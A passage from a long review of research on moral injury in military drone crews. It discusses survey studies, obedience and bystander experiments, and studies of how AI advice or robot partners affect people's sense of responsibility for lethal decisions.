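The US Air Force School of Aerospace Medicine, which had also run Chappelle's surveys, has since tried to fill the gap. For *A Model of Moral Injury Antecedents in U.S. Air Force RPA Personnel*, Colon Rivera, Tett and colleagues (2026) gave three questionnaires to about 375 people on active duty. In the first, participants reported how often their work had exposed them to 16 kinds of combat event. The team sorted these into six groups: events involving non-combatants, friendly forces, enemy forces, violent acts, the use of weapons, or a sense of responsibility. In the second, participants reported how much support they got from their leaders and other members of their unit. The third was the Moral Injury Events Scale, which mixes exposure and distress. The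 answers fell into three clusters, covering wrongs that people had witnessed, wrongs of their own, and betrayal.

Events that involved non-combatants or made crew members feel responsible had the strongest links to moral injury scores, especially to the witnessing cluster. Across all events, exposure mattered about twice as much as support. Support was linked mainly to betrayal, and this link was stronger for support from leaders than for support from peers.

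To compare the strength of these links, the team used a measure called partial eta squared. People's moral injury scores differ from the average, and if you square all these differences and add them up, you get the total variation. An analysis of variance divides this total into a part that goes with exposure, a part that goes with support, a part that goes with particular combinations of the two, and a remainder that nothing in the analysis explains. For exposure, the measure is:

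partial eta squared = exposure part ÷ (exposure part + unexplained remainder)

If 6 units of variation are associated with exposure and 94 are unexplained, partial eta squared is 6 ÷ 100, or 0.06. The measure is called partial because it leaves out the variation associated with support. The team treats 0.01 as weak, 0.06 as moderate and 0.14 as strong. "Twice as strongly" seems to mean that the average partial eta squared for exposure was about twice that for support. Because the measure is based on squares, the larger correlation would be only about 1.4 times the smaller.

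The team paired each of the 16 kinds of event with each of the two sources of support and analyzed each pair against four outcomes (the three clusters and the overall score), for a total of 128 analyses. Each analysis tested whether exposure mattered, whether support mattered, and whether support changed the effect of exposure, making 384 tests in all. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, one test in twenty comes out significant by chance, so about 19 would do so even if nothing in the survey were related to anything else.

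Colon Rivera and colleagues dealt with this by comparing the share of significant results in whole groups of tests with the 5 per cent expected by chance. This is better than picking out single results, but the tests overlap. The answers about any one kind of event appear in eight of the analyses, and the overall score repeats what is in the three clusters, so a few unusual respondents could produce a run of significant results.

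The findings about support as a buffer are the most affected by this. If support were a buffer, seeing more terrible things would raise scores less for people with good leaders than for everyone else. Some results for events involving non-combatants fit this pattern. Others were more complicated, and the team lists a "reverse buffer" among the possible explanations, perhaps because people with supportive leaders also worry more about disappointing them. Effects of this kind turned up two to three times as often as expected by chance, so roughly a third to a half of them are probably due to chance.

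The questionnaires also overlap. One covers how often people have been exposed to events such as those involving non-combatants, and another covers whether they have seen things that were morally wrong. Someone who has watched a missile kill a child will probably report it on both, whether or not it has done her lasting harm. Part of the link between non-combatants and witnessing therefore comes from people reporting the same event twice. The result for leaders has a similar weakness, because the betrayal cluster also includes items about leaders, and few people who feel betrayed by their leaders would describe them as supportive.

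A study of this design also can't show what causes what, because it compares different people's answers and doesn't follow anyone from before a strike to afterwards. Colon Rivera and colleagues call exposure "a powerful driver" of moral injury, and they may be right, since guilt felt now can't have caused an earlier strike. But guilt can change how often a person remembers such strikes and whether she feels responsible for them. Moral injury could also easily affect how people rate the support they receive, as when an analyst gives her leaders a low mark because she feels betrayed by a commander who lied to her.

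The study's 375 participants also did not include anyone who had already left the job. The researchers suggest that people who went through the most injurious events may be more likely to quit, which would make heavy exposure look less harmful than it is.

Even so, the result on responsibility is worth taking seriously, because it fits older research on guilt in Vietnam veterans and because a person's sense of responsibility might change when other people or machines share in the decision. The result concerns events that made people feel responsible, whatever their actual part in them, so an analyst who thinks she should have spoken up could report as many such events as the pilot who fired.

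### Close on the screen

Armies have long assumed that killing gets easier with distance, and there is some evidence for it. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s, people were less willing to obey an order to hurt someone when the victim was near. A Reaper pilot may be 7,000 miles from the target. The distance protects crews in one respect, because nobody is shooting at them, and this probably helps explain why they have less PTSD than troops who come home from a war zone.

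*The Distance Paradox* recounts that, for most of history, physical and psychological distance grew together as weapons reached farther. Peter Lee, a British scholar who has studied the Royal Air Force's Reaper crews, thinks the drone's cameras have changed this. A Reaper crew is farther from the enemy than a bomber crew but sees far more of him, so the people who may have to kill him see him as human again. Lee calls this close view "visual intimacy".

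An airman quoted in Lee (2019) had killed from both a conventional aircraft and a Reaper, and was surprised that the body reacted the same way: a dry mouth, hair standing up on the neck, a sick feeling in the stomach. In an American interview study, about 74 per cent of drone pilots reported an emotional reaction to their first strike, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The figure hardly changed with a pilot's previous job or combat experience. Joseph Campo, the Air Force officer who ran the study, had set out to examine a fear that drone pilots might be "morally disengaged". C4ISRNET's *RPA crews react emotionally to combat, study finds* (2015) reports that the pilots told him they held themselves personally responsible for using weapons seriously. An emotional reaction is not a moral injury, however, and a pilot who tells a fellow officer that he takes killing seriously is giving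 the expected answer. Chappelle's group published research in 2018 on what crews feel during and after strikes.

Much of the closeness comes from watching the same person for a long time. Seth Norrholm, lead author of the 2023 review, told Army Times that crews may follow one person for weeks or months, and sometimes for years. They see him play football and eat with other people, and then may receive an order to kill him the next day. The pilot of a fast jet usually knows the target as a set of coordinates. Pilots of manned aircraft, Otto said, "get out of there as soon as possible," while drone crews stay to see the result. They inspect the damage, which can mean looking for survivors and identifying which bodies are children's, and they may have to watch the recording again.

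Crews also watch things they cannot stop. A British sensor operator whom Lee calls Simmo was back at work eighteen hours after returning, and saw someone behead a prisoner while "being powerless to do anything about it". Simmo killed nobody that day, but on Litz's account a moral injury can begin with witnessing such an act. Dave Blair, a former Predator pilot, and House, a counsellor to drone crews, write that watching comrades on the ground go through something is different from going through it yourself. Blair had flown three tours in Iraq in gunships before he moved to drones.

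Drone crews go home after each shift, so a pilot can be in combat over the Middle East and with his family an hour later. Troops who deploy together usually have comrades around them in the evening who know what happened that day. Wallace and Costello cite Hernando Ortega, a military doctor, who argued that deploying together builds a bond that protects people against combat stress, and that drone crews miss out on it. Secrecy makes this worse, because pilots often can't tell their spouses what is troubling them. If shame grows when people hide what they have done, as Litz's model holds, these working conditions could increase it. Norrholm says that the services have tried to separate work and home more clearly, but that the long-term effects of switching between them every day are not yet well understood.

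Some crew members can answer their own doubts. Another whom Lee quotes does "not take life easily" but feels secure in the thought that killing an insurgent may save a soldier on the ground. Somebody who had watched over the same patrol for a month would have good reason to think so. Long watching can therefore reassure crews as well as trouble them, and this reassurance may be why many seem to come through without lasting harm. That thought would be less help to a pilot who later learned that the supposed insurgent was a well-digger.

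### An experiment on distance

Interviews can't isolate the effect of distance, because drone crews who work far from their targets also always work long shifts and use powerful cameras. Petras, ten Oever and Jansma (2016), in *The Effect of Distance on Moral Engagement*, tried to isolate it with a video game. Thirty volunteers watched a virtual desert where either a soldier in uniform or a civilian in jeans appeared for one second at a time. In half of the trials the figure stood about two metres away, and in the other half the player saw it from above. Fifteen volunteers had instructions to shoot the soldier and spare the civilian. The other fifteen had to press the same button, but only to "detect" the man in green.

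The researchers recorded brain activity through electrodes on the scalp. The alpha rhythm tends to weaken as people become more alert. Before a figure appeared, it was weaker in the close view than in the view from above, but only among people instructed to shoot. An early response to the figure itself showed the same pattern. The researchers concluded that distance reduces moral engagement, and suggested that this might apply to drones.

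The researchers had been more interested in a later signal, the N2, which is thought to grow when a person is torn between two responses. If shooting someone at close range causes more moral conflict, the N2 should have been larger in the close view mainly for the shooters. It was larger in the close view for both groups, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The researchers calculated that they would have needed 31 people in each group to detect an effect of the size they saw.

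The comparison was also flawed because only the shooters heard a shot and saw the soldier fall. They may have been more alert because they expected something unpleasant. When the researchers asked afterwards, everyone in the "detect" group also said that they had been shooting.

The experiment modestly supports the idea that a distant view makes people less alert when they are about to shoot. It provides little evidence about Reaper crews, because the distant figure was small, a stranger, and visible for only a second, which is closer to what a bomber pilot sees. To test Lee's claim, some players would need to watch the same man from above for three weeks, see him carry his son to a doctor, and then receive the order to shoot. Arousal before a shot also differs from guilt after it, so a crew could be calm when it fires and still be unable to live with what it learns the next morning.

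### Crews outside the American sample

In 2017 Wallace and Costello found only American studies of drone operators' mental health. There has been some work elsewhere, including Lee's in Britain and *The contribution of personal and seniority variables*, which examined stress symptoms among Israeli operators. The Israeli study describes a gap between where operators are physically and where they are psychologically, and suggests that this can leave them feeling helpless. Israeli operators live much closer to the fighting than crews in Nevada do, and they may be protecting their own families, so American results may not apply to them.

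The American findings apply even less well to Ukraine. The pilot of a short-range drone there often works from a cellar a few kilometres from the front while the enemy tries to find and kill him, so he probably feels a fear that Reaper crews are spared. He may also see a man's face in the last second before the video cuts out, then pick up the next drone and do it again. But he usually lives with his unit, and few people around him doubt that the war is just. American data can't show whether these conditions make moral injury more or less likely than it is among crews in Nevada.

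### The study that Congress ordered

Section 737 of the US defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to study the mental health of people who operate drones in combat, according to Task & Purpose's *Congress wants to screen drone operators for PTSD, depression*. The Pentagon must measure how common PTSD, depression, anxiety, burnout and moral injury are among drone crews and the analysts who study combat images and assess targets. It must then compare them with aircrew who fly combat missions in manned aircraft and with personnel in combat roles on the ground, as DefenseScoop's *Annual defense policy bill calls for psychological study on drone operators, analysts* (2025) explains.

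The law also names the strains that the study has to evaluate:

- shift work and lost sleep
- watching lethal operations from far away
- emotional disengagement and isolation
- exposure to civilian casualties or traumatic images

In an earlier draft of the provision, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–8*, Horsford (2025) also requested an assessment of whether existing help was adequate and easy to get, and recommendations on screening and treatment. Army Times reports that the final law kept both requests.

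President Trump signed the act on 18 December 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), and the Pentagon has one year to send Congress an unclassified report. There was no sign of a published report by early December 2026.

If the Pentagon does the study well, it could correct several faults of the earlier work by comparing moral injury and PTSD in the same people and using proper comparison groups. Georgia Butcher, an anthropologist who has studied drone personnel, told DefenseScoop that it was "long overdue" for such research to include analysts, who take part in the decisions and work from the same information as the crew. She would also include communications staff, who make no decisions but watch the same video.

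The study will still depend on what people are willing to tell their employer. Drone personnel may keep quiet if they think they could lose their jobs for answering honestly, and much of what troubles them may be classified. Molly Campbell, who studies drones at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, expects the results to cover the remote strikes of the war on terror but not the short-range drone fighting seen in Ukraine, of which American forces have very little experience. The list of strains also leaves out how much of the work of finding and choosing the target was done by software.

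## How responsibility thins out in groups and chains of command

Everyone who takes part in a drone strike can see the killing as partly someone else's doing. People feel less responsible when others share in a decision or could act, an effect psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Most of the evidence comes from laboratory experiments in which students dealt with a sick stranger or a mild electric shock, not a real death.

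### Bystanders who could have helped

In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) tested whether people help less when others could help too. They put New York University students in separate rooms to discuss college life over an intercom. One speaker said he was prone to seizures. On his second turn he began to stammer, choke and beg for help, and after about two minutes his microphone went dead. Every voice except the student's own was a recording. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student could not find out what anyone else was doing. Darley and Latané varied how many other people each student thought were listening.

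| Other listeners, as the student believed | Students | Reported the seizure before it ended | Average time to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

The victim's chance of getting help fell less than these figures suggest. If five people each have a 31 per cent chance of reporting the seizure before it ends, and act independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84 per cent, almost the same as with a single listener. But help would come later, and in a strike an objection that comes a minute late may be no use. After 45 seconds, about half of the lone listeners had gone for help, and nobody who believed that four others were listening had.

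Darley and Latané concluded that the presence of others reduces feelings of personal responsibility, but they inferred this from the students' behavior. Students who thought others were listening said this had made no difference to them. Many of those who never reported the seizure had trembling hands and asked whether the man was all right. Darley and Latané thought these students were still undecided, and far from indifferent. An analyst who leaves an objection to somebody else may be just as upset, and may have more to reproach herself for afterwards.

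The researchers offered three reasons for the delay: bystanders share the duty to help, they share any blame, and each can assume that someone else has already acted. That last assumption can be factually wrong. An analyst who assumed a colleague had phoned the pilot might feel entirely responsible on learning that nobody had.

Later research narrowed the finding. In 2011 Peter Fischer and colleagues pooled experiments with more than 7,700 participants and found that people help less, on average, when others are present, but that the effect is weaker in dangerous emergencies. In 2019 Richard Philpot and colleagues examined security-camera footage of 219 public disputes in Amsterdam, Lancaster and Cape Town. At least one bystander stepped in about nine times out of ten, and this was more likely when more people were present, though each person may still have been less likely to act. People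 in a street can also see what the others are doing, which the intercom prevented. Analysts watching the same video from different buildings fall between these two cases, because they can read one another's messages but can't see who is reaching for a phone.

### Milgram's divided task

In the standard version of Milgram's obedience experiments, a volunteer called the "teacher" gave a "learner" a stronger shock for each wrong answer, from 15 volts up to 450. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity* reports that all the volunteers went to at least 300 volts and 65 per cent went to 450. Milgram then varied how close the volunteer was to the learner and how directly the volunteer took part.

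| The volunteer's part | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Did a secondary task while someone else gave the shocks | 92.5% |
| Gave the shocks from another room | 65% |
| Gave the shocks in the same room | 40% |
| Forced the learner's hand onto a shock plate | 30% |

The first three figures appear in Macmillan's *Table 9.3 Results for Some of Milgram's Experimental Conditions*, and the last appears in Knowt's revision notes, *Obedience*.

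The 92.5 per cent figure is the most relevant to a divided targeting process, but it doesn't mean that nearly everyone was willing to give the shocks. Another actor operated the switch, while the volunteer read out the questions and had only to carry on with his own job. A staff officer who matches aircraft to targets is in a similar position if he doubts one of the targets. He doesn't have to hurt anyone himself, and he can stop taking part only by making a scene.

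Obedience also depended on closeness to the person giving orders, falling to 20.5 per cent when the experimenter gave his instructions by telephone. A drone crew's distance from its target should, on Milgram's figures, make obedience easier, but the crew often gets its orders by radio or chat, which might make refusal easier.

Comparing these percentages is risky. Tomasz Grzyb, a Polish psychologist quoted by Medical Xpress (2024), points out that Milgram ran the versions as separate experiments at different times, so something other than distance may have changed between them. They also involved only men, though a version of the standard experiment with women gave the same 65 per cent. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 versions with 740 participants, of whom 43.6 per cent went to the end. It found eight factors that influenced obedience, including how close the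 volunteer was to the learner and how indirect the volunteer's part was. This makes the pattern more convincing than any single pair of results, but the analysis uses data from the same experiments.

Other critics doubt Milgram's account of his results. Nobody knows how many volunteers suspected that the shocks were fake. *Manufacturing Pessimism* describes archival research suggesting that he adjusted the procedure until it produced high obedience, and argues that he reported the results selectively. According to scholars cited in a Macmillan textbook, he also understated his volunteers' distress and overstated how much they learned about the deception afterwards. Their distress matters for moral injury because it means that many people obeyed while uneasy about what they were doing.

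The readiness to obey wasn't peculiar to the 1960s. In *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, Grzyb and Dolinski (2025) repeated Milgram's procedure up to 150 volts, and 36 of 40 people in the usual role pressed every switch. Milgram thought that such people enter an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as instruments of someone else's will. But counting switches doesn't show whether they feel less responsible, because a person could press every switch and still feel wholly to blame.

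### Judging a fraction of a second

People who have just hurt someone may play down their part when asked about it, so many researchers use an indirect measure of the sense of agency, the experience of causing an outcome through one's own action. A participant presses a key, hears a tone 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds later, and estimates the delay. People tend to judge the delay as shorter when they press the key voluntarily than when someone else pushes their finger down. Researchers call this effect intentional binding and interpret a shorter estimate as a stronger sense of agency.

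Some psychologists doubt that the estimates measure agency. Marc Buehner has argued that the interval seems to shrink whenever people believe that one event caused another, whether or not they intended it. If he is right, a longer estimate might mean only that the causal link between the key press and the tone seemed weaker. The method also captures only the moment when people act, and guilt may come much later.

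### Following, giving and passing on orders

Emilie Caspar, a Belgian neuroscientist, and her colleagues have used this method to study obedience without Milgram's deception. For *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain* (Caspar, Christensen et al., 2016), they recruited 60 women in pairs, who took turns as "agent" and "victim". Some agents could earn five pence at a time by taking it from the victim, and others by giving her a real, painful shock. In one set of 60 trials the agent chose freely. In another, the experimenter stood beside her and told her each time whether to do it. When free to choose, agents in the shock group gave shocks about half the time.

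The agents estimated the delay at 370 milliseconds on average when they chose freely and 437 under orders, which was close to their estimates when the experimenter had pushed their finger down. The difference between free and ordered trials was about the same whether or not the agent did any harm on that trial, so the estimates seem to reflect being told what to do more than any discomfort about hurting someone. In a second experiment with 22 women, agents rated their responsibility at 87 per cent when free to choose and 35 per cent under orders. Their brains also responded less strongly under orders to the tone that accompanied the outcome.

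In the first experiment, every agent did the free trials before the ordered ones, so her estimates might have drifted as she grew tired or bored. Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018), in *Only giving orders?*, varied the sequence and still found longer estimates under orders. They wanted to know whether the agency a person loses by obeying passes to the commander. Thirty-six women worked in groups of three, each taking a turn as commander, agent and victim.

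Agents judged the delay at 437 milliseconds when they chose and 487 when they obeyed. Commanders' estimates were nearly the same whether they gave the orders (477) or watched the agent choose (475). By this measure, neither the agent nor the commander had a strong sense of having caused an ordered shock.

Ratings of responsibility followed a different pattern, with commanders putting their own at about 82 per cent and obedient agents putting theirs at 41. These add up to more than 100, so the women weren't dividing a fixed amount of blame. Caspar and her colleagues suspect that commanders reported what they knew they ought to feel. But a commander may know that the shock was her decision and lack only the bodily experience of pressing the key.

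In a second experiment with 33 women, the commanders did press a key, which displayed the order on the agent's screen. Their estimates still didn't depend on whether the agent had to obey. This is only a partial answer, because the delay they judged now included the agent's reaction time.

Behaviour also differed between the two experiments. In the first, women ordered slightly more shocks as commanders than they gave as free agents, 32 against 29 out of 60. In the second, they ordered 31 and gave 36. The victim in the second experiment couldn't tell whether the commander had ordered a shock or the agent had chosen to give it, and Caspar and colleagues suggest that free agents took advantage of this. People may therefore do more harm when nobody else can trace a decision to them, even if they know they made it themselves.

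Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues (2022), in *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, studied people in the middle of the chain, who receive an order and pass it on. They tested 40 people in a brain scanner and another 48 with electrodes on the scalp. Intermediaries rated their responsibility at about 56 per cent in both groups. When the same people chose what to order another person to do, they rated it at 81 per cent in the scanner group and 76 per cent in the electrode group.

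Judged delays did not differ between the two roles among the 28 people with usable data. No participant in this study gave a shock directly, so the sense of agency could have been low in both roles or high in both. Brain responses to the sight of the victim's twitching hand were also similar, but with usable scans from 23 people, the researchers could have detected only a large difference. In some comparisons, these responses looked weaker than those of people who had given shocks themselves in an earlier experiment, but the two experiments tested different people.

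About a quarter of the intermediaries refused to pass on at least some orders to give a shock. Among the 48, those who felt more responsible as commanders also ordered fewer shocks. Feeling responsible may have restrained them, or people who had decided to order few shocks may have found it easier to accept responsibility for them.

### Another person who might have acted

A person's sense of agency can weaken even when nobody gives an order. *Beyond self-serving bias* (Beyer, Sidarus and colleagues, 2017) compared trials in which participants acted alone with trials in which someone else could have acted instead. Participants had the same control over the outcome in both, and it was obvious who had caused it, but they reported less agency when another person might have acted. The feedback-related negativity, a brain signal that appears when people learn how an action has turned out, was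 also weaker in those trials, which suggests that participants were paying less attention to the consequences.

A follow-up experiment makes it less likely that this was excuse-making. In *Losing Control in Social Situations*, participants lost points in a game, sometimes with a co-player who could have acted first. If they were looking for someone to blame, the co-player's presence should have lowered their sense of agency most after heavy losses. Yet it lowered it by about the same amount however many points they lost. The researchers think the co-player's presence interferes earlier, while a person is still planning and carrying out the action.

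*Shared responsibility decreases the sense of agency in the human brain* reports similar evidence from a gambling experiment. Participants made choices alone, with a partner or in a group, and sometimes had no choice. They claimed more responsibility for good results than for bad ones, but this bias was no bigger with others than alone.

### Which kind of sharing applies to which step

Diffusion of responsibility can thus describe three situations that share little except that each involves more than one person. They tend to arise at different steps of a strike.

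| Reason for feeling less responsible | Nearest experiment | Steps where it mainly applies |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else could act | The seizure on the intercom | Fixing, tracking and assessing, when many people watch the same video |
| Someone else ordered it | Shocks given under orders | Engaging, and passing on an approval |
| One did only a part | Reading questions while another person gives shocks | Finding and selecting |

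Approval is the hardest step to classify. An officer who approves a strike resembles Caspar's commander, since she decides and someone else fires. But she also relies on a target location that others identified and a weapon that others chose, and her own superior may be pressing her to hurry. She may see herself as only one of many people involved until the strike is over, and then feel responsible for having approved it.

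At other steps, one person may have all three reasons. The sensor operator guides the missile on the pilot's command, the pilot could call the strike off, and neither of them selected the target. The experiments don't show whether having all three reasons has more effect than having one good one.

Later findings can weaken some of these reasons more than others. If an inquiry finds that all six people watching a video saw the pipe being unloaded and said nothing, none of them can go on believing that someone else was dealing with it. The pilot was still following an order whatever the inquiry finds, though he may feel betrayed if the order was based on a lie. Having done only part of the work offers the least protection to the person whose part went wrong, such as the analyst who first called a drilling rig a launcher. Software can now take over any of these other people's roles, and it may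 not have the same effect on those who remain as a human would.

### Moral disengagement

The psychologist Albert Bandura treated shared responsibility as one of several ways people avoid condemning themselves. He thought that most people refrain from cruelty because they expect to feel bad about it, and he called the ways they prevent that feeling moral disengagement. They may justify the act by its purpose, describe it in bland words, or compare it with something worse. They may say that an authority or the whole group is responsible. They may also play down the harm, regard the victims as less than human, or blame them for it. *Social Agency as a continuum* notes that people in an experiment by Bandura and two colleagues behaved more aggressively when they shared responsibility.

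If a supervisor feels less responsible because of a story she tells herself, as Bandura's account suggests, a photograph of the dead well-diggers might make her stop believing it years later, and on Litz's model the injury could begin then. If her sense of agency was weak from the start, as Beyer's results suggest it could be, she may have no such story to stop believing, though she might still be horrified to discover how little attention she had paid.

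Few studies measure guilt more directly. *Changes of Causal Attribution by a Co-actor in Situations of Obvious Causality* cites research in which violent offenders who had acted in groups reported less guilt than those who had acted alone. This fits the idea that sharing responsibility protects people from guilt, but offenders who join groups may differ from those who don't, and they have companions to blame. In the first 2018 experiment, Caspar's volunteers rated how bad they felt about the shocks on a scale from −3 to 3. They averaged 0.51 as agents and 0.77 as commanders, too small a difference to mean much. None of them reported distress at follow-up, but every victim had agreed to the shocks, and every agent and commander had taken a turn as the victim.

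## What changes when the decision is shared with a machine

An officer who approves a target that software has nominated shares the decision with something that can't feel guilty and that no court can punish. She might feel as responsible as if she had found the target herself, or she might feel that the matter was settled before it reached her. Experiments support both possibilities. The results depend a good deal on how much choice the machine left people, and on whether researchers compared them with people working alone or people working with a human colleague.

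### A partner that might have acted

Beyer's experiments showed that people feel less agency when another person could have acted in their place. In *Attribution of intentional agency towards robots reduces one's own sense of agency* (2020), Ciardo, Beyer and colleagues repeated the test with a robot. Thirty volunteers watched a balloon on a screen inflate towards a pin and could stop it by tapping a cube. The longer they waited, the fewer points they lost, but they lost the most if the balloon burst. They played half of the blocks alone. In the other half, a small robot called Cozmo sat opposite with its own cube, and volunteers lost nothing if Cozmo stopped the balloon first. After each round, they rated from 1 to 8 how much control they had felt over the number of points lost.

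When the volunteers stopped the balloon themselves, they rated their control at 6.50 on average when alone and 6.23 when the robot Cozmo was also playing. A light showed who had acted, and the volunteers lost slightly fewer points with Cozmo there, so neither confusion about who had acted nor worse results can explain the drop.

Thirty other people played with a faulty air pump instead of a robot. The pump sometimes broke down before the balloon burst, which saved the player's points just as Cozmo's tap did. They rated their control at 5.72 with the faulty pump and 5.82 with a working one, not a significant difference. In a third experiment, 26 people played with Cozmo on one day and with a human on another. Their ratings fell from 6.58 to 6.28 when they had a partner, and the drop was similar for the robot and the human. Ciardo and colleagues conclude that people feel less sense of agency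 when they share a task with anything they see as acting on purpose.

The contrast with the pump is weaker than it looks. The drop was significant in one group and smaller and non-significant in the other, but the two drops may not differ from each other. The people with the pumps also gave lower ratings throughout. Twenty-six people are too few to rule out a modest difference between a robot and a human partner.

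Cozmo also has a body and moves. Ciardo and colleagues think this matters, because in earlier experiments people who shared a task with a desktop computer did not feel the agency over its actions that they felt over a human partner's. Targeting software has no body, and an officer looking at yellow boxes on a map may think of it more as a pump than as a partner. How her colleagues talk about it might change that. *Exploring human-autonomous interactions* (Lo Bue, Prével and Salatino, 2026) describes a study by Petersen and Almor in which people assigned responsibility for a harm differently depending on whether they read that "Dr. AI" had advised someone or that someone had used an AI system for advice. The wording had less effect on people who knew such systems well.

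Seeing purpose in a machine can also make people feel more involved in what it does. *Human-likeness and attribution of intentionality predict vicarious sense of agency* (Roselli, Ciardo and colleagues, 2022) found that people felt some agency over a humanoid robot's actions, especially if they tended to attribute intentions to robots. *When performing actions with robots* (Navare, Ciardo and colleagues, 2024) found that the feeling of acting jointly with a robot likewise depended on seeing it as intentional. These results give some support to Alexander's view that operators may come to feel a weapon's acts as their own. A supervisor who thinks of the software as a colleague might therefore feel less in control of her own approval and more implicated in everything the software did before she gave it.

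### Cadets with an AI adviser

The experiments that most closely resemble work in a targeting cell come from the Royal Military Academy in Brussels. In *Fire! Do Not Fire!* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2023), 31 cadets played drone operators looking at a grid that stood for a radar display. Each grey square represented ten allied soldiers, and in two-thirds of the trials one white square represented an enemy. If a cadet left the enemy alone, it would kill five allies. An attack would kill the enemy but could also kill nearby allies, with a probability that fell from 50 per cent in the next square to 10 per cent five squares away.

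The sensible choice in the hard trials depends on the expected loss, which is the number of allies at risk multiplied by the chance that they die. If 20 allies have a 30 per cent chance of dying, the expected loss is 20 × 0.3 = 6, which is more than the five lives the attack saves. At 20 per cent, the expected loss is 4, so the attack is worth making.

Each cadet worked with three levels of help. At the lowest, the cadet could click on the enemy to mark the danger zone in blue. The middle level added a coloured scale that showed the overall risk to allies. The highest level replaced the scale with a yes-or-no recommendation based on the expected losses. After each block of trials, the cadets rated how responsible they felt for their decisions, from −100 (not at all) to 100 (entirely). Their ratings averaged 84 with the blue zone, 72 with the risk scale and 59 with the recommendation.

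Both lower ratings differed significantly from 84 but not from each other, so it's uncertain whether a recommendation reduces felt responsibility more than a summary of the risks does. Armed forces often distinguish software that informs from software that decides, but these cadets felt less responsible even when the software only informed them.

The Belgian cadets did not attack significantly more or less often with more help. Overall, they attacked in 54 per cent of the hard trials. An Australian Army paper, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision Making in Military Contexts*, similarly found that image-recognition software made no significant difference to simulated decisions to shoot in simple situations, where people trusted their own eyes. Across all trials, the Belgian cadets picked the option with the lower expected loss 96 per cent of the time with the recommendation and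 93 per cent with the risk scale. So they seem to have felt much less responsible for nearly the same decisions.

The cadets also estimated the delay between confirming a choice and hearing a tone, the indirect measure of agency that Caspar's group uses. Their estimates didn't change with the level of help. By contrast, Berberian and colleagues found in a 2012 flight simulator study that people's estimates showed less agency as automation increased. Salatino and colleagues suggest that ratings of responsibility depend more on social cues and on people's beliefs about their situation. If that is right, the cadets' ratings may have reflected how responsible they thought a person with a computer adviser ought to feel. The cadets' time estimates did show less agency in the hard trials than in the easy ones, the opposite of what the researchers expected.

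A second experiment put civilians and buildings at risk as well as allies. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025), 36 cadets and officers made each decision in either 15 seconds or 4, with or without AI advice. They then saw a picture of the outcome and rated their responsibility for it. Their ratings averaged 75 without the AI and 69 with it. Time pressure made less difference, with averages of 73 at 15 seconds and 71 at 4. The effect of the AI was about a quarter as large as the fall from the blue zone to the recommendation in the earlier experiment. Seeing the outcome may make a decision harder to disown, but the tasks differed in too many ways to be sure.

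The preprint *Split-Second Decisions* reports a similar experiment in which the AI was sometimes obviously wrong. Cadets and officers again felt less responsible with the AI, especially when they had to hurry, but they seemed to adjust their sense of responsibility when its advice was wrong. How responsible a supervisor feels when she approves a strike may therefore be a poor guide to how she'll feel after learning that the software misidentified a drilling rig as a launcher.

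None of these Belgian experiments included a human adviser, so the loss of responsibility might come from having any help at all. An American study, *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), compared robot and human advisers, but it measured influence rather than responsibility. Sixty-two military cadets worked for three months with either a robot assistant or a human one, then faced a dilemma that traded soldiers' lives against civilians'. Their assistant recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which sacrificed all the civilians. Twenty of the 41 cadets with a robot then changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. No comparison group answered twice without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds anyway, but the similar rates give no sign that cadets discounted advice because it came from a machine.

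### People who take more of the blame

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*. In four online studies with a total of about 1,800 people, participants imagined a two-member bank team that had done something wrong, such as discriminating against loan applicants. For some participants the team was two people, and for others it was a person and an AI system. The story didn't reveal which member had caused the problem.

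In three studies, people who imagined themselves on the team rated their own responsibility higher when their teammate was an AI (48, 59 and 56 out of 100) than when it was a human (41, 48 and 45). Participants who judged somebody else on the team also gave that person 9 to 14 points more when the teammate was an AI. In the study that covered both perspectives, people still rated themselves less responsible than others, giving themselves 56 points with an AI teammate and another person 64.

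Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this to perceived autonomy. Participants saw the AI as confined by its instructions and its place in the organisation, and the human as the one who could have questioned or overruled it. Their beliefs about whether the AI had a mind did not explain the effect. The studies weren't preregistered. Also, someone who only imagines a bad loan decision has done nothing wrong and has nothing to fear, so accepting blame is easy.

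The table shows these results alongside the earlier ones. Each change is a share of the rating scale's range, which is a crude way to compare different questions but shows roughly how large the effects are.

| Experiment | What the researchers compared | Change in people's ratings of themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Ciardo and colleagues, first experiment | Playing alone, then with a robot | 4% lower |
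| Salatino and colleagues, radar grid | Lowest level of help, then a recommendation | 13% lower |
| Salatino and colleagues, time limits | No AI, then AI advice | 3% lower |
| Nyilasy and colleagues | A human teammate, then an AI teammate | 7–10% higher |

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies make different comparisons. The first three rows compare people who had a machine's help with people who had less help or none. Nyilasy and colleagues compared a machine with a human colleague and tested nobody alone. A machine could easily make people feel less responsible than they would alone but more responsible than they would beside another person. Ciardo's third experiment included all three conditions and found no such difference between robot and human partners, but it was small and measured control over lost points rather than blame for a harm.

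The effects are also small compared with that of a direct order, which cut people's ratings of their own responsibility by more than half in Caspar's 2016 experiments. The machines in the table gave advice or could act before the person did, and people remained free to choose what to do.

### Handing over the task

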